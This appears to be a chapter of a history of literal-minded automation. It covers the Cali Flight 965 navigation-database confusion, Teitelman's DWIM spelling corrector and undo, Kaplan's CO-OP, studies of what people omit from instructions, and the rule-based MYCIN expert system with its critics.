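The trouble began with a different command. Shortly before 21:35 the controller cleared the flight to Cali and asked the crew to report when they passed Tulua, a beacon on the way. The captain took this as permission to fly straight to Cali and entered a direct course. The computer then removed every point between the aircraft and Cali from the display, including Tulua. This was correct in one sense, since a direct course has no intermediate points, but the captain had promised to report passing Tulua. The crew flew past it without noticing and searched for it when it was already behind them. Boeing had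 developed a version of the software that kept such points on the display, but this aircraft did not have it.

At 21:36:31 the controller offered a different runway, 19, which the flight could approach directly from the north. The pilots conferred for four seconds and accepted. They now had to find and study the new chart, reprogram the computer and descend faster than planned, all at once. A minute later the captain asked to go straight to Rozo, a beacon just short of the runway. The approach chart identified Rozo by the letter R, so one of the pilots typed "R".

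The computer listed twelve beacons with that identifier, nearest first. The first was Romeo, in Bogotá, some 130 miles east-northeast of Cali. Rozo was not on the list. The pilot selected and executed the first entry, and the aircraft turned left towards the mountains while still descending. According to a University of Bielefeld reconstruction, the command took effect at 21:37:40 and the turn lasted 87 seconds without comment from the crew. However, 69 seconds into the turn, the voice recorder captured the first officer asking where they were.

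The crew realised that they were off course and turned right to get back in line with the runway. They ordered this second turn themselves, using a control that sets the heading directly. They had flown east for about a minute, so there was now high ground between them and the airport, and the turn took them into it. Popular accounts often leave out this turn, which gives the impression that the aircraft hit a mountain on its way to Bogotá.

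### Why "R" meant Romeo

Jeppesen Sanderson, which supplied both the charts and the database, explained to the investigators why the beacon was missing. The Colombian government had assigned the letter R to both Romeo and Rozo. Someone reading a paper chart can tell them apart by seeing which is near the runway. A database cannot hold two entries under the same key, and the country code that usually separates duplicates was the same for both. The company entered beacons near larger cities first, so Romeo got the letter. When its staff tried to enter Rozo as R, the computer rejected it, so they followed the industry's naming rules and stored it under its full name. Pilots could then call up Rozo only by typing "ROZO", which Aeronautica Civil found this crew did not know.

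Unlike a shell user who types a stray space, the pilot had good reason to expect a different result. He typed the letter printed on his chart, and the investigators called his choice of the first beacon on the list a logical assumption. The chart and the computer gave that letter different meanings, though both meanings were official and came from the same company. Like the shell, the computer followed only its own definition.

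The computer was working. Its memory showed no loss of function during the previous ten flights, and its data were current. It also held most of the facts that would have shown the command to be unsuitable, including its own position, Romeo's coordinates and an approach to Cali that the crew had entered earlier. Comparing them would have revealed that a descending aircraft was turning away from its destination. The computer had no information about the terrain, which its display did not include, but it needed only a rule for making that comparison to detect the problem with Romeo.

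The system also had a confirmation step, the same kind of safeguard that the users at Illinois had resisted. In simulator tests, typing "R" produced a dashed white line that ran off the edge of the map to the east-northeast, and the aircraft did not turn until someone pressed "execute". The airline required pilots to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before pressing it. The crew did neither, which the investigators attributed mainly to time pressure the pilots had put on themselves. A confirmation step depends on the user having attention to spare, and the crew had the least to spare when they needed to check the route.

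Aeronautica Civil gave four probable causes, all concerning the crew. The pilots failed to plan and carry out the approach adequately and used the automation badly. They continued despite many signs that they should stop. They lost track of their height, the terrain and the beacons, and they did not return to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing. Aeronautica Civil also criticized the equipment in its analysis. It found that the disappearing waypoints had made it harder for the crew to know where they were, that the differences between chart and database were confusing, and that pilots learned how to operate the system without learning the logic behind it. The NTSB, the American safety board that had assisted the inquiry, sent the Federal Aviation Administration 17 recommendations in its *Safety Recommendation* (1996).

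The computer's literal execution of its instructions explains the first wrong turn and the disappearance of Tulua. The naming rules made the wrong turn likely, and skipping the check allowed it to happen. But the crew decided to accept the new runway, to keep descending while lost and to turn back towards the airport. The flight would very probably have survived if the computer had refused the course to Romeo, or if the pilots had climbed as soon as they did not know where they were.

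### "Dumb and dutiful"

Earl Wiener, a researcher on human factors in aviation at the University of Miami, is credited with calling cockpit computers "dumb and dutiful", but the original source is uncertain and the attribution is best treated as an anecdote. His published doubts about automation are better documented. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, questioned whether automating a task always makes the whole system safer (the passage is reproduced in the pilots' forum thread *Weiner's Laws*). Aeronautica Civil cites a 1989 NASA report in which Wiener recorded experienced pilots asking "What's it doing now?" about their flight computers. One of the maxims that circulate as his laws, as printed in Aviation Week's *Wiener's Laws*, is that every solution creates a new problem, and the best one can hope for is that the old problem was bigger. The naming rule that stored Rozo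 under its full name fits this maxim rather well, because it solved the problem of duplicate keys, which affected every entry in the database, but could mislead pilots who read the chart.

The computer at Cali can fairly be called "dutiful", but "dumb" needs qualification, because Aeronautica Civil credits the same system with calculating performance faster and more accurately than any pilot. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) also acknowledges that cockpit automation improved safety as well as creating new difficulties.

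The speedbrakes on Flight 965, though much simpler than a computer, also stayed as the crew had set them. The crew had extended these wing panels, which help an aircraft lose speed and height, during the descent. When the ground warning sounded at 21:41:15, they applied full power and raised the nose but did not retract the speedbrakes, and nothing in the aircraft retracted them automatically. The voice recording ends 13 seconds after the warning. Aeronautica Civil tried to find out whether the aircraft would have cleared the ridge with the speedbrakes retracted, but the simulators could not reproduce the flight precisely enough to tell.

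## Programs that guessed what the user meant, 1966 to 1990

The obvious remedy for a command interpreter that takes mistakes literally is a program that corrects them. Warren Teitelman, a researcher at the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, wrote the best-known early example and named it DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". According to Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual*, he introduced it in 1968 into a family of Lisp programming systems. The family had begun at the same firm in 1966 and later became Interlisp.

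### How DWIM corrected an error

DWIM acted only when an error occurred. *Automated programmering* (Teitelman, 1972) gives the example of a user who types `DEFIN` instead of `DEFINE` when trying to define a function. Lisp has no function called `DEFIN`, so an error occurs. An ordinary system would have printed a message and stopped, but the system in the example passed the unknown word to DWIM.

*Automatic Error Correction*, a chapter of the Interlisp manual, describes how DWIM handled a word it did not recognize. DWIM first tried a series of fixed repairs. For instance, if the word contained an 8 or a 9, DWIM treated the digit as a parenthesis typed without the shift key. If no such repair applied, it compared the word with a short list of known ones, because searching every name in the system would have been too slow. The list depended on where the error had occurred. For an unknown variable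 inside a function, DWIM used the names of that function's variables. For a typed command, it used common functions and those the user had recently called.

Each comparison produced a score:

agreement = 1 − (disagreements ÷ letters in the longer word)

For most corrections, DWIM required a misspelled word to agree with a known word by at least 70%. `CONX` differs from `CONS` in one letter out of four, so the two agree by 75%. Two missing letters matter less in a long word, so `PRTTYPRNT` agrees with `PRETTYPRINT` by 82%, while `CS` agrees with `CONS` by only 50%. DWIM ignored single transpositions and doubled letters, so `NAD` matched `AND` perfectly. If two known words tied for closest, as `CONS` and `COND` do for `CONZ`, DWIM made no correction and the user got the ordinary error.

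After DWIM found a match, its next step depended on where the mistake was. If the user had just typed the line, DWIM printed the corrected word and carried on without asking. If the mistake was in a stored function, the correction would change her program, so in "cautious" mode DWIM displayed the change and waited for approval. If she didn't respond within a set interval, DWIM went ahead with most corrections, which was convenient if she had started a long computation and left the room. In "trusting" mode it made most of these changes without asking.

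The name DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", overstates what the program did. DWIM dealt with errors that another Lisp programmer could have corrected without knowing what the user's program was for. Although it no longer executed every line literally, it had a record of what the user had typed and no information about her purpose.

Teitelman reported that DWIM "almost never" corrected an error wrongly, and the manual repeats this claim based on experience with perhaps fifty users. His paper also gives statistics from 11 sessions by eight users. All except Teitelman were unaware that anyone would see the figures, which makes the data more credible. But the figures count the spelling corrections DWIM made, not how many were wrong, so "almost never" is the designer's impression.

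### Why it came with an undo command

DWIM could help only with words that were undefined in Lisp. In another of Teitelman's examples, a user removes a property from every item on a list called `ELTS` and then realises that she meant the list called `ELEMENTS`. Both lists exist, so no error occurs and DWIM never runs. A program like DWIM would not have caught the stray space in `rm * .o` in time either.

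The system had `UNDO` for mistakes like these. It kept a history of what the user had typed and what each command had changed. Before a command altered a list or a variable, the system saved the old contents so that `UNDO` could put them back. The user could reverse one command and keep the work she had done since, which she would have lost by restoring a saved copy of everything. She could also reverse an `UNDO`, and so switch back and forth between two versions of her data.

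Saving the old contents so that an operation could be undone took time and space. The system automatically used the undoable version of each operation for typed commands, since these rarely involved long computations. In a program that repeated an operation thousands of times, the programmer could choose a faster version that saved nothing. Teitelman anticipated the objection that undo would encourage sloppy habits, and replied that people had made the same complaint about interactive computing in general. He thought users who did not have to foresee every consequence would pay more attention to the hard parts of their problem.

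Undo also made guessing safer, because users could reverse DWIM's own corrections. Teitelman argued that a wrong guess created no extra work, since an error had already occurred and the user would have had to step in anyway. The user did also have to notice the wrong guess, interrupt the computation and undo the change, but this usually took little time. The manual concludes that "no harm is done" even when DWIM is wrong, but a footnote adds that a mistaken correction might start a destructive computation that lost information before the user could interrupt it. Teitelman's group had not seen this happen when they wrote the footnote.

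### The deletion at Xerox PARC

By 1972 Teitelman had moved to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). A well-known story about his time there closely matches the footnote. It appears under *DWIM* in a revised edition of the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang that its readers compiled and updated over many years.

According to the story, Teitelman had added a DWIM feature to PARC's command interpreter. The editor there named backup files by adding `$` to the file name, so a programmer who wanted to free disk space typed `delete *$`, meaning every file whose name ended in `$`. There were no backup files, so the program printed a message that it could not find `*$` and was assuming he meant `delete *`, then began to delete everything on the disk. The programmer stopped it after it had deleted about half a dozen files.

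This is a retold anecdote. The entry names Teitelman but not the programmer, and gives no date or source. The anecdote is also missing from early editions of the glossary. The 1977 edition by Steele, Finkel and Woods has no entry for DWIM and mentions it only to illustrate the word "hairy", in the sentence "DWIM is incredibly hairy". The early-1980s version by Steele, Finkel and colleagues, in *The Jargon File*, defines DWIM as able to guess, "sometimes even correctly", what the user intended, but does not tell the story.

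According to the Jargon File's *Revision History*, the file then hardly changed for seven years. A new version, *The Jargon File* (1990), was in draft by June of that year. The story therefore probably entered the file in 1990 or later, though it may be older, since the revisers merged in most of the text of a 1983 book version. The programmer stops the deletion with a "Vulcan nerve pinch", which also suggests a late date, because the December 1990 edition traces the term to users of the Amiga, a computer first sold in 1985. But an editor could have added the phrase to an older story.

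The manual gives some evidence on whether this could have happened. Under the ordinary scoring, `*$` and `*` agree in one character out of two, or 50%, so DWIM should not have made the correction. But the manual also describes a special case in which a `$` in a misspelled word stands for any run of characters, including none, so `FOO$` matches both `FOO1` and `FOO`. If the feature at PARC treated the dollar sign this way, `*$` would have matched `*`. This mechanism is speculative. It is better established that Interlisp made most corrections to typed commands without asking for approval, a rule the later *Interlisp-D Reference Manual* also describes.

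If the story is true, taking the command literally would have done no harm. An ordinary command interpreter would have found no file ending in `$` and correctly deleted nothing. The programmer had typed exactly what he meant, but the program treated his instruction as a mistake and replaced it with another. The case is therefore not an example of any of the three gaps illustrated by the office worker's papers.

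Teitelman's approval rule depended on where the error occurred. His program asked the user before changing stored functions, but usually not before correcting typed commands. This is a rough guide to harm as long as a wrongly corrected command can be undone. But deletions are typed commands too, so the rule could allow a wrong correction to delete files without approval, and the undo system in his paper saved the old contents of lists and variables, not of files.

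The entry also claims that DWIM suited Teitelman's own typing errors but mishandled other people's, so some users said the name stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine". That conflicts with Teitelman's account, in which users could adjust the program to their habits, but neither side counted the errors. For example, DWIM could be more cautious about transpositions for someone who hunts for each key, since slow typists transpose letters less often than fast ones.

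### When a guess is worth making

A designer can decide whether a program should guess by comparing what the user loses when it guesses wrong with what she loses when it refuses to guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program guesses correctly 95% of the time and that the user spends 5 seconds retyping the command if it refuses. She loses nothing when it guesses correctly.

If a misspelled command only displays something, a wrong guess might waste 30 seconds, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 seconds. That is less than the 5 seconds of typing saved, so guessing is better than refusing. If the command deletes files, a wrong guess might mean spending four hours, or 14,400 seconds, reconstructing them. The expected loss is then 0.05 × 14,400 = 720 seconds, or 12 minutes, to save the same 5 seconds of typing.

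| Command | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Display, misspelled | 5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Deletion, no undo | 5 seconds | 720 seconds |
| Deletion, undone in 30 seconds | 5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

Guessing saves time on average when the chance of error multiplied by the time lost to an error is less than the time lost to a refusal. At 95% accuracy, a wrong guess must take less than 100 seconds to put right. Guessing at the unrecoverable deletion would be justified only if the program were wrong less than once in 2,880 attempts. The last row of the table shows why it was sensible for Teitelman to pair guessing with undo, which makes the guess worthwhile without making it more accurate.

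Asking first seems to be a good compromise only if the user reads the question. If she always reads it and takes 2 seconds to answer, asking takes about 2.25 seconds on average, including the retyping after a wrong guess. If she approves one wrong guess in ten without reading it, the expected time lost for a deletion without undo rises to about 74 seconds, and refusing is better again. The crash at Cali, where the pilots pressed "execute" without verifying the route, suggests that this is a realistic worry. DWIM also treated no response as approval.

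The calculation applies the 95% figure to every command, but it probably did not hold for `delete *$`. An unknown word is good evidence of a typing error, because people rarely type nonsense on purpose. A pattern that matches no files is much weaker evidence, because there are often no files of a given kind.

### Kaplan's answers to questions about nothing

A literal answer can also mislead when a request matches nothing. In the late 1970s S. Jerrold Kaplan, then a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, studied this problem in programs that answered questions about a database. He described his solution in *Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System* (1982).

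Suppose a user asks a program which students failed a certain course last spring, not knowing that the university did not offer it then. The program answers "none", and she wrongly concludes that the students did well. If she asks how many passed, it answers "zero", and only then might she think to ask whether the course was offered. Both answers are true, but her first question assumed that the course had taken place, and a clerk at the registry would have told her immediately that it had not.

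Kaplan's program, CO-OP, translated each question into a network of sets and the relations between them. Here the sets would include students, the course and the spring term, and the relations would include taking the course, failing it and offering it in a term. If the full query found something, CO-OP reported it. If it found nothing, CO-OP ran smaller queries made from connected parts of the network, to check, for example, whether the database listed the course and whether anyone had offered it that spring. If one of these also found nothing, CO-OP reported that instead of "none". If they all found something, "none" was a suitable answer, because the course had run and nobody had failed it.

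This needed very little knowledge about universities. Kaplan relied on a fact about conversation, that people do not usually ask a question when they already know that only one answer is possible. Someone who asks who failed therefore presumably believes that somebody could have failed. The question supplies the belief to test, and the database supplies the test, so Kaplan could move the method to another subject without writing a new set of rules about it. (Such a move would still require a new vocabulary.)

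CO-OP had an advantage over the program in the PARC story because it did not replace the user's request. Given `delete *$`, a program that worked the same way would have reported that there were no backup files, which would have satisfied the programmer. But CO-OP treated a missing record as a missing event, which is wrong if a clerk forgot to enter the course. It also checked for false beliefs only when an answer came back empty, so a user who asked for the average mark in a course with one student would get a number with no warning that it came from a single mark. Kaplan's evidence was mostly the working program and examples of its answers, which show that the method is possible but not how often users need it.

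### What people leave out of instructions

Lance Miller, a psychologist at IBM, studied what people leave out when they write instructions. For *Natural Language Programming* (1981), he asked college students who were not programmers to write directions in ordinary English for another person to follow. The students wrote directions for six problems, each of which involved finding and arranging information in files.

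The students wrote very differently from programmers. They seldom specified what to do when a condition failed, and they rarely described repetition step by step. Instead they gave one instruction for a whole group of records and left the reader to apply it to each one. They also used words such as "them" and "these", which the reader had to connect to something earlier. An invented example is "Find the employees over 50 and put them in order of salary". It omits what to do with employees whose age is missing from the file and whether the highest salary comes first.

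Miller's study controlled the problems and the form of the task, so it is better evidence than anecdotes about careless users. But the students were writing for people, and it is sensible to leave out what a human reader can supply. The study does not establish that the students would have left out the same things when writing for a computer.

In *Language-Independent Conceptual "Bugs" in Novice Programming* (1986), the educational psychologist Roy Pea traced several common mistakes by beginning programmers to what he called a superbug. Novices worked as though a hidden mind in the programming language could interpret what they intended.

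One of his examples is a short program in BASIC, a language many schools taught. An early line tells the computer to print a greeting if a variable equals 10, and later lines change the variable until it reaches 10. Many students expected the greeting to appear then, as if the computer were still checking the earlier condition. The computer tests the condition only once, when it reaches that line. The students' expectation would be reasonable for a human listener, since a person told "if the bell rings, open the door" would keep listening for the bell. Other students left steps out of their programs because the steps seemed obvious, or inferred a program's purpose from its overall shape and predicted that the computer would carry it out.

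Pea inferred that students believed the computer had a mind from how they wrote and explained programs, but he did not claim that they would have agreed. The inference is weaker than a direct measurement, since a student may have forgotten the rule for `IF`. But students made similar mistakes in different programming languages, which makes it less likely that the design of any one language caused them. Together with Miller's results, these mistakes suggest that people don't reliably state the conditions they usually leave out, even when they are instructing a machine.

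### English or a formal language

Computers could accept ordinary English and recover what people leave out, or people could learn notations that force them to be explicit. Jean Sammet, who worked on programming languages at IBM, argued for English in *The Use of English as a Programming Language* (1966). She argued that people who had problems for computers to solve but did not want to learn a special notation could already express those problems in English.

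The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra attacked the idea of programming in ordinary language in his 1978 essay *On the Foolishness of "Natural Language Programming"*. He thought its supporters wrongly saw the formality of programming languages as a burden when it was a benefit. A formal language has a few simple rules, and following them prevents much of the nonsense that is hard to avoid in English, where a sentence can sound reasonable without meaning anything definite. As historical evidence, he argued that mathematics stagnated while people wrote it in words and advanced when they adopted symbols. He supposed that if computers had understood only native languages from the start, programmers would have spent their effort building a formal language on top.

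He also denied that accepting English would simply move work from the person to the machine. The two would still have to communicate, and a looser means of communication might increase the work for both. A computer given Miller's directions, for example, would have to fill in every case they left out, and the writer would then have to find out how it had done so.

Dijkstra's argument is strong for a large program that many people will depend on, because somebody has to be able to check it. It is weaker for a single question to a database, where learning a notation may be more trouble than an occasional misunderstanding. A formal language also prevents fewer mistakes than the essay suggests. The Lisp beginners and experts who needed DWIM were all using one, and both `rm * .o` and Teitelman's removal of a property from the wrong list were valid, unambiguous commands that did not do what the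 user wanted.

So someone still has to notice and supply the unstated conditions, the writer if the instructions are in a formal language and the reader if they are in English. Teitelman hoped that later versions of his assistant would represent "the intent behind a user request", so that users could be less specific. Work on training language models to follow instructions has since revived that ambition. DWIM had no representation of intent. It could determine that `DEFIN` was one letter short of `DEFINE`, but not whether defining the function would have results the user wanted.

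## MYCIN: good advice from rules without common sense, 1972 to 1984

DWIM worked mainly from spelling, but the builders of expert systems gave their programs a lot of information about one narrow subject. MYCIN, one of the best known, advised doctors on bacterial infections. A group at Stanford University began work on it in 1972, and its original designers, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, wanted it to explain its advice as well as give it. It dealt first with blood infections and later with meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord.

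Doctors often have to choose antibiotics for such infections before a laboratory has identified the organism. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the project's own book, the builders found considerable evidence that doctors frequently chose badly. The builders' research aim was to find out whether rules alone could hold enough medical knowledge for a program to perform like an expert.

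Experts in infectious disease supplied MYCIN's rules, and doctors seeking advice supplied the facts about their patients. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes this arrangement, in which engineers help experts build a system that other people then use. The person relying on a rule was therefore usually not the person who could explain why it was there.

### From a goal to a question

MYCIN stored most of its medical knowledge as production rules, if-then statements that a program applies whenever their conditions match the recorded facts. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives a short example: if an organism is round and gives a negative result on the Gram stain, a standard laboratory test, there is strong evidence that it belongs to the genus *Neisseria*.

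Rule 543, known as the steroids rule, better shows how MYCIN worked when laboratory results were lacking. The version below is reworded from the slightly simplified English in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982).

If:

1. the infection to be treated is meningitis,
2. the only evidence about its cause is circumstantial,
3. the infection is bacterial, and
4. the patient is taking corticosteroids (drugs that weaken the immune response),

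then the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

The numbers are certainty factors, which express how strongly the conditions support each conclusion.

MYCIN reasoned backwards from a goal, such as finding the organism behind the meningitis, and collected the rules whose conclusions were relevant to it. To apply Rule 543, it had to settle all four of the rule's conditions. Any condition not already settled by the record became a new goal, and MYCIN either looked for rules about it or asked the doctor.

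In Clancey's example, MYCIN's 23rd question is whether the patient, J. Smith, is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weak defences against infection. Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. MYCIN displays Rule 343, under which a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed. The doctor types WHY again and gets Rule 395, under which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. A third WHY brings up Rule 543, whose first three conditions are already established. The doctor then answers no. MYCIN applies Rules 343 and 395 to conclude that Smith has not received corticosteroids, so the fourth condition of Rule 543 fails and the rule adds no evidence for *E. coli*.

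So MYCIN settled a question about Smith's medication without asking it. This saved the doctor time, but only a doctor who had taken steroids into account would have answered question 23 correctly. Suppose Smith was taking steroids, but the doctor answered no to that question because Smith otherwise seemed healthy. Both rules carry a certainty factor of 1.0, so MYCIN would have recorded as definite that Smith was not taking steroids. Clancey does not report such a mistake, and an attentive doctor might have prevented it by using the WHY command.

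### Combining two pieces of evidence

A rule's certainty factor measured how strongly to believe its conclusion if its conditions were definitely true. When the conditions were less than certain, MYCIN reduced the result in proportion. For example, if it had 0.5 certainty that Smith's meningitis was bacterial and full certainty of the other conditions, Rule 543's support for *E. coli* would fall from 0.4 to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

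Suppose instead that all four conditions are certain and that Smith also has a very low white blood cell count. Another rule links a count below 2.5 units to the same three bacteria, with factors of 0.75 for *E. coli* and 0.5 for each of the others. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them by the formula

combined certainty = *a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

MYCIN multiplies the second rule's factor by the gap between the first rule's factor and full certainty, then adds the result to the first factor. For *E. coli*, Rule 543 leaves a gap of 0.6, so the combined figure is 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.85. The order of the rules does not affect the result.

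| Possible cause | Steroids rule | White-cell rule | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The combined figures add up to 2.0, so they cannot be the probabilities of three competing explanations. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976) describes the underlying numbers as doctors' estimates of how far a piece of evidence tends to prove or disprove something. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) explains that a factor also partly reflected how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. An expert could therefore give a fairly high factor to an organism that was uncommon but dangerous to miss.

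The formula treats the two rules as separate evidence, although Clancey's analysis suggests that they overlap. Steroids weaken the immune system, and a low white-cell count is a sign that it is already weak. Both rules then point to bacteria that normally live in the body and can cause infection when its defences fail. If the count has established that Smith's defences are poor, the fact that he takes steroids should add less. But neither rule mentions weakened immunity, so the formula gives the steroids full weight. Heckerman and Shortliffe's *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* later described the method's theoretical and practical limitations and recommended a similar representation based on probability theory.

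The overlap may have made little difference to patients' prescriptions. MYCIN tried to choose drugs that would work against every organism with enough evidence. Here that would probably mean all three organisms, whether *E. coli* scored 0.75 or 0.85.

### Ten patients and eight judges

The best evidence about MYCIN's advice comes from a blinded comparison with human prescribers. In an earlier evaluation, on blood infections, the judges knew which recommendations were MYCIN's and disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) hid the source of each recommendation from the judges, which was especially important because several of the researchers belonged to the MYCIN project.

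A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods and its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records. They included at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN received only the information in a written summary of each case. Five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student worked from the same summaries, with any reference books they liked and no time limit. The hospital's actual treatment made a tenth set of prescriptions.

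Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the 100 prescriptions. They read the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer program. They rated each one as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases a majority accepted, out of 10 | Treatable infections left uncovered |
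|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

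MYCIN scored highest, but it led the best of the five faculty specialists, who averaged 55.5%, by only two ratings out of 80. A statistical test showed that the ten prescribers had not all done equally well, but it did not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. The results support the conclusion that MYCIN prescribed about as well as they did. Three of the five specialists were eminent enough to have qualified as judges.

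The judges also disagreed with one another, so the 65% doesn't measure how often MYCIN was right. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone. Four judges had prescribed the same, while the other four wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. In all ten cases, though, MYCIN prescribed drugs that would have worked against the organism eventually found. So did the hospital's own doctors, but they tended to prescribe several broad drugs at once. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one or none would have been enough.

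Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases was a small number, and mentioned less formal tests on several hundred others. A more important limit here is that every patient had infectious meningitis, and a person had already decided which facts belonged in the summary. The comparison shows that MYCIN performed very well on the problems it was built for, but not how it would respond to a description of a different kind of patient.

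### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey joined the project in 1975 and later built GUIDON, which used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He and his colleagues were surprised by how little the explanations helped students, and he traced the problem to what the experts had left out of the rules.

One of his examples is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth, which people do not want, so doctors should avoid it. The rule contains only the age and the prohibition, without the reasoning that connects them.

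In ordinary cases the missing steps make no difference. They are the same for every young child, so repeating them would waste effort. Clancey found that doctors often could not explain rules they believed and followed, or explained them so slowly and tentatively that they had evidently not been reasoning through the steps. In such cases the expert, like MYCIN, goes straight from the patient's age to the prohibition.

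Clancey observed that an expert can break a rule in a difficult situation because he can reason about its justification. Suppose a six-year-old has an infection that will probably kill her, and tetracycline is the only available drug likely to stop it. A doctor who knows that the rule protects the girl's teeth will see that he should break it. MYCIN would have had her age and the name of the drug, but no record that the rule protected teeth, so it could not have weighed discoloured teeth against death. Someone could have added an exception for this case, but without a record of the reason for it, MYCIN could not have extended the exception to cases its author had not foreseen.

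The WHY command told the doctor which rule MYCIN was using and which goal the rule served, but not the reason for the rule itself. The builders could store a written justification with each rule, but MYCIN could not reason with that text. Wallis and Shortliffe give another example of a missing reason. One rule called for combining the antibiotic carbenicillin with a drug of another class, but did not state that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

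Sources differ on the age in the tetracycline rule. It is eight in Clancey's 1982 report and 1983 article, but Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, quotes it from an essay he wrote in April 1975 as "less than 7 years old". The builders may have changed the rule in the meantime, or one of the figures may be a slip. Clancey also warns in the 1982 report that its medical examples are only illustrations, so it is not certain which figure MYCIN used. A seven-year-old could have tetracycline under one version but not the other. A doctor who knows the reason for the rule can treat the limit as approximate, because neither birthday makes a sudden difference to a child's teeth, but MYCIN could only compare the child's age with the number in the rule.

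Writing out the reasons would not have been a simple fix. Clancey pointed out that a chain of reasons can always be extended. One could ask how the drug binds to bone, then which molecules are involved, and soon reach the theory of chemical bonds. Searle similarly argued that there are always more background assumptions to add to a sentence, but Clancey thought an explanation could stop once it reached something the listener already understood. He also doubted that rules rewritten around causes would diagnose well, since doctors can seldom confirm every step by which an infection develops. They mostly use their knowledge of causes to check a diagnosis they have already made.

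The builders largely accepted this analysis. *Major Lessons from This Work* concedes that MYCIN's rules had the same form whether they recorded a cause, a definition or a coincidence. For example, a hospital might by chance have seen *E. coli* infections in a higher proportion of left-handed than right-handed patients. A rule based on that would look just like one based on a drug's known side effect. The builders replied that MYCIN performed well without these distinctions, and the blinded comparison supports this. Their later experience suggested that separating the different kinds of knowledge would mainly make a system easier to build, maintain and understand.

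### McCarthy and the cholera patient

John McCarthy, another Stanford computer scientist, had argued since 1958 that programs needed common sense. In his 1984 lecture on expert systems, he praised MYCIN's results and accepted that it worked reasonably well if its user had common sense and understood the program's limitations. He then described a test that exposed those limitations.

When told that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy thought this would probably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were up. Cholera damages the intestines, and the resulting fluid loss can kill the patient while the antibiotic is still working.

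McCarthy explained the result by listing what MYCIN could represent. His list included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness, death, doctors or hospitals. Although MYCIN recorded facts about the current patient, it could not compare that patient's infection with another's. It could connect an organism with a drug, but it could not represent the patient dying while the drug took effect.

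*Common Sense Knowledge* also notes that MYCIN's rules chose a treatment from the facts about the patient without predicting what the treatment would do. The doctors who wrote the rules had considered the effects beforehand, and for meningitis they had done this well enough that MYCIN did not need to. For cholera, evidently, nobody had. The builders also had no ready-made method for making such predictions. Two processes affect the cholera patient at once, the drug killing the bacteria and the disease draining his body, and McCarthy called conveniently expressing common sense about concurrent events a major unsolved problem of AI.

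The absence of illness and death from MYCIN's list is only part of the explanation. An expert could have written a rule that called for replacing fluids whenever the organism was cholera, and MYCIN could have followed it without representing death. Such a rule would have produced the right advice only for cholera. Because MYCIN could not represent dying, it could not infer that fluids were needed, so it depended on someone having anticipated each such danger.

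The cholera advice resembles the discarded lease in the example of the office worker's desk. The experts wrote rules that matched drugs to bacteria, assuming but not stating that the patient would live long enough for the drugs to work. MYCIN was context-blind about that assumption and applied the rules exactly as written. It was not gaming a goal, because it did not search for a shortcut to one.

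McCarthy's more general objection was that a production rule ties a fact to one procedure, while people can use the same fact in many ways. Someone who knows that objects often make a noise when they collide can use this to make a noise, avoid making one, explain one they have heard, or predict that a dog will bark if an intruder steps on gravel. The objection also applies to MYCIN's tetracycline rule, which provided only for withholding the drug. Someone who knows that tetracycline discolours growing teeth can use the fact to choose a drug, to explain an older child's stained teeth, or to decide that the treatment is worth the staining.

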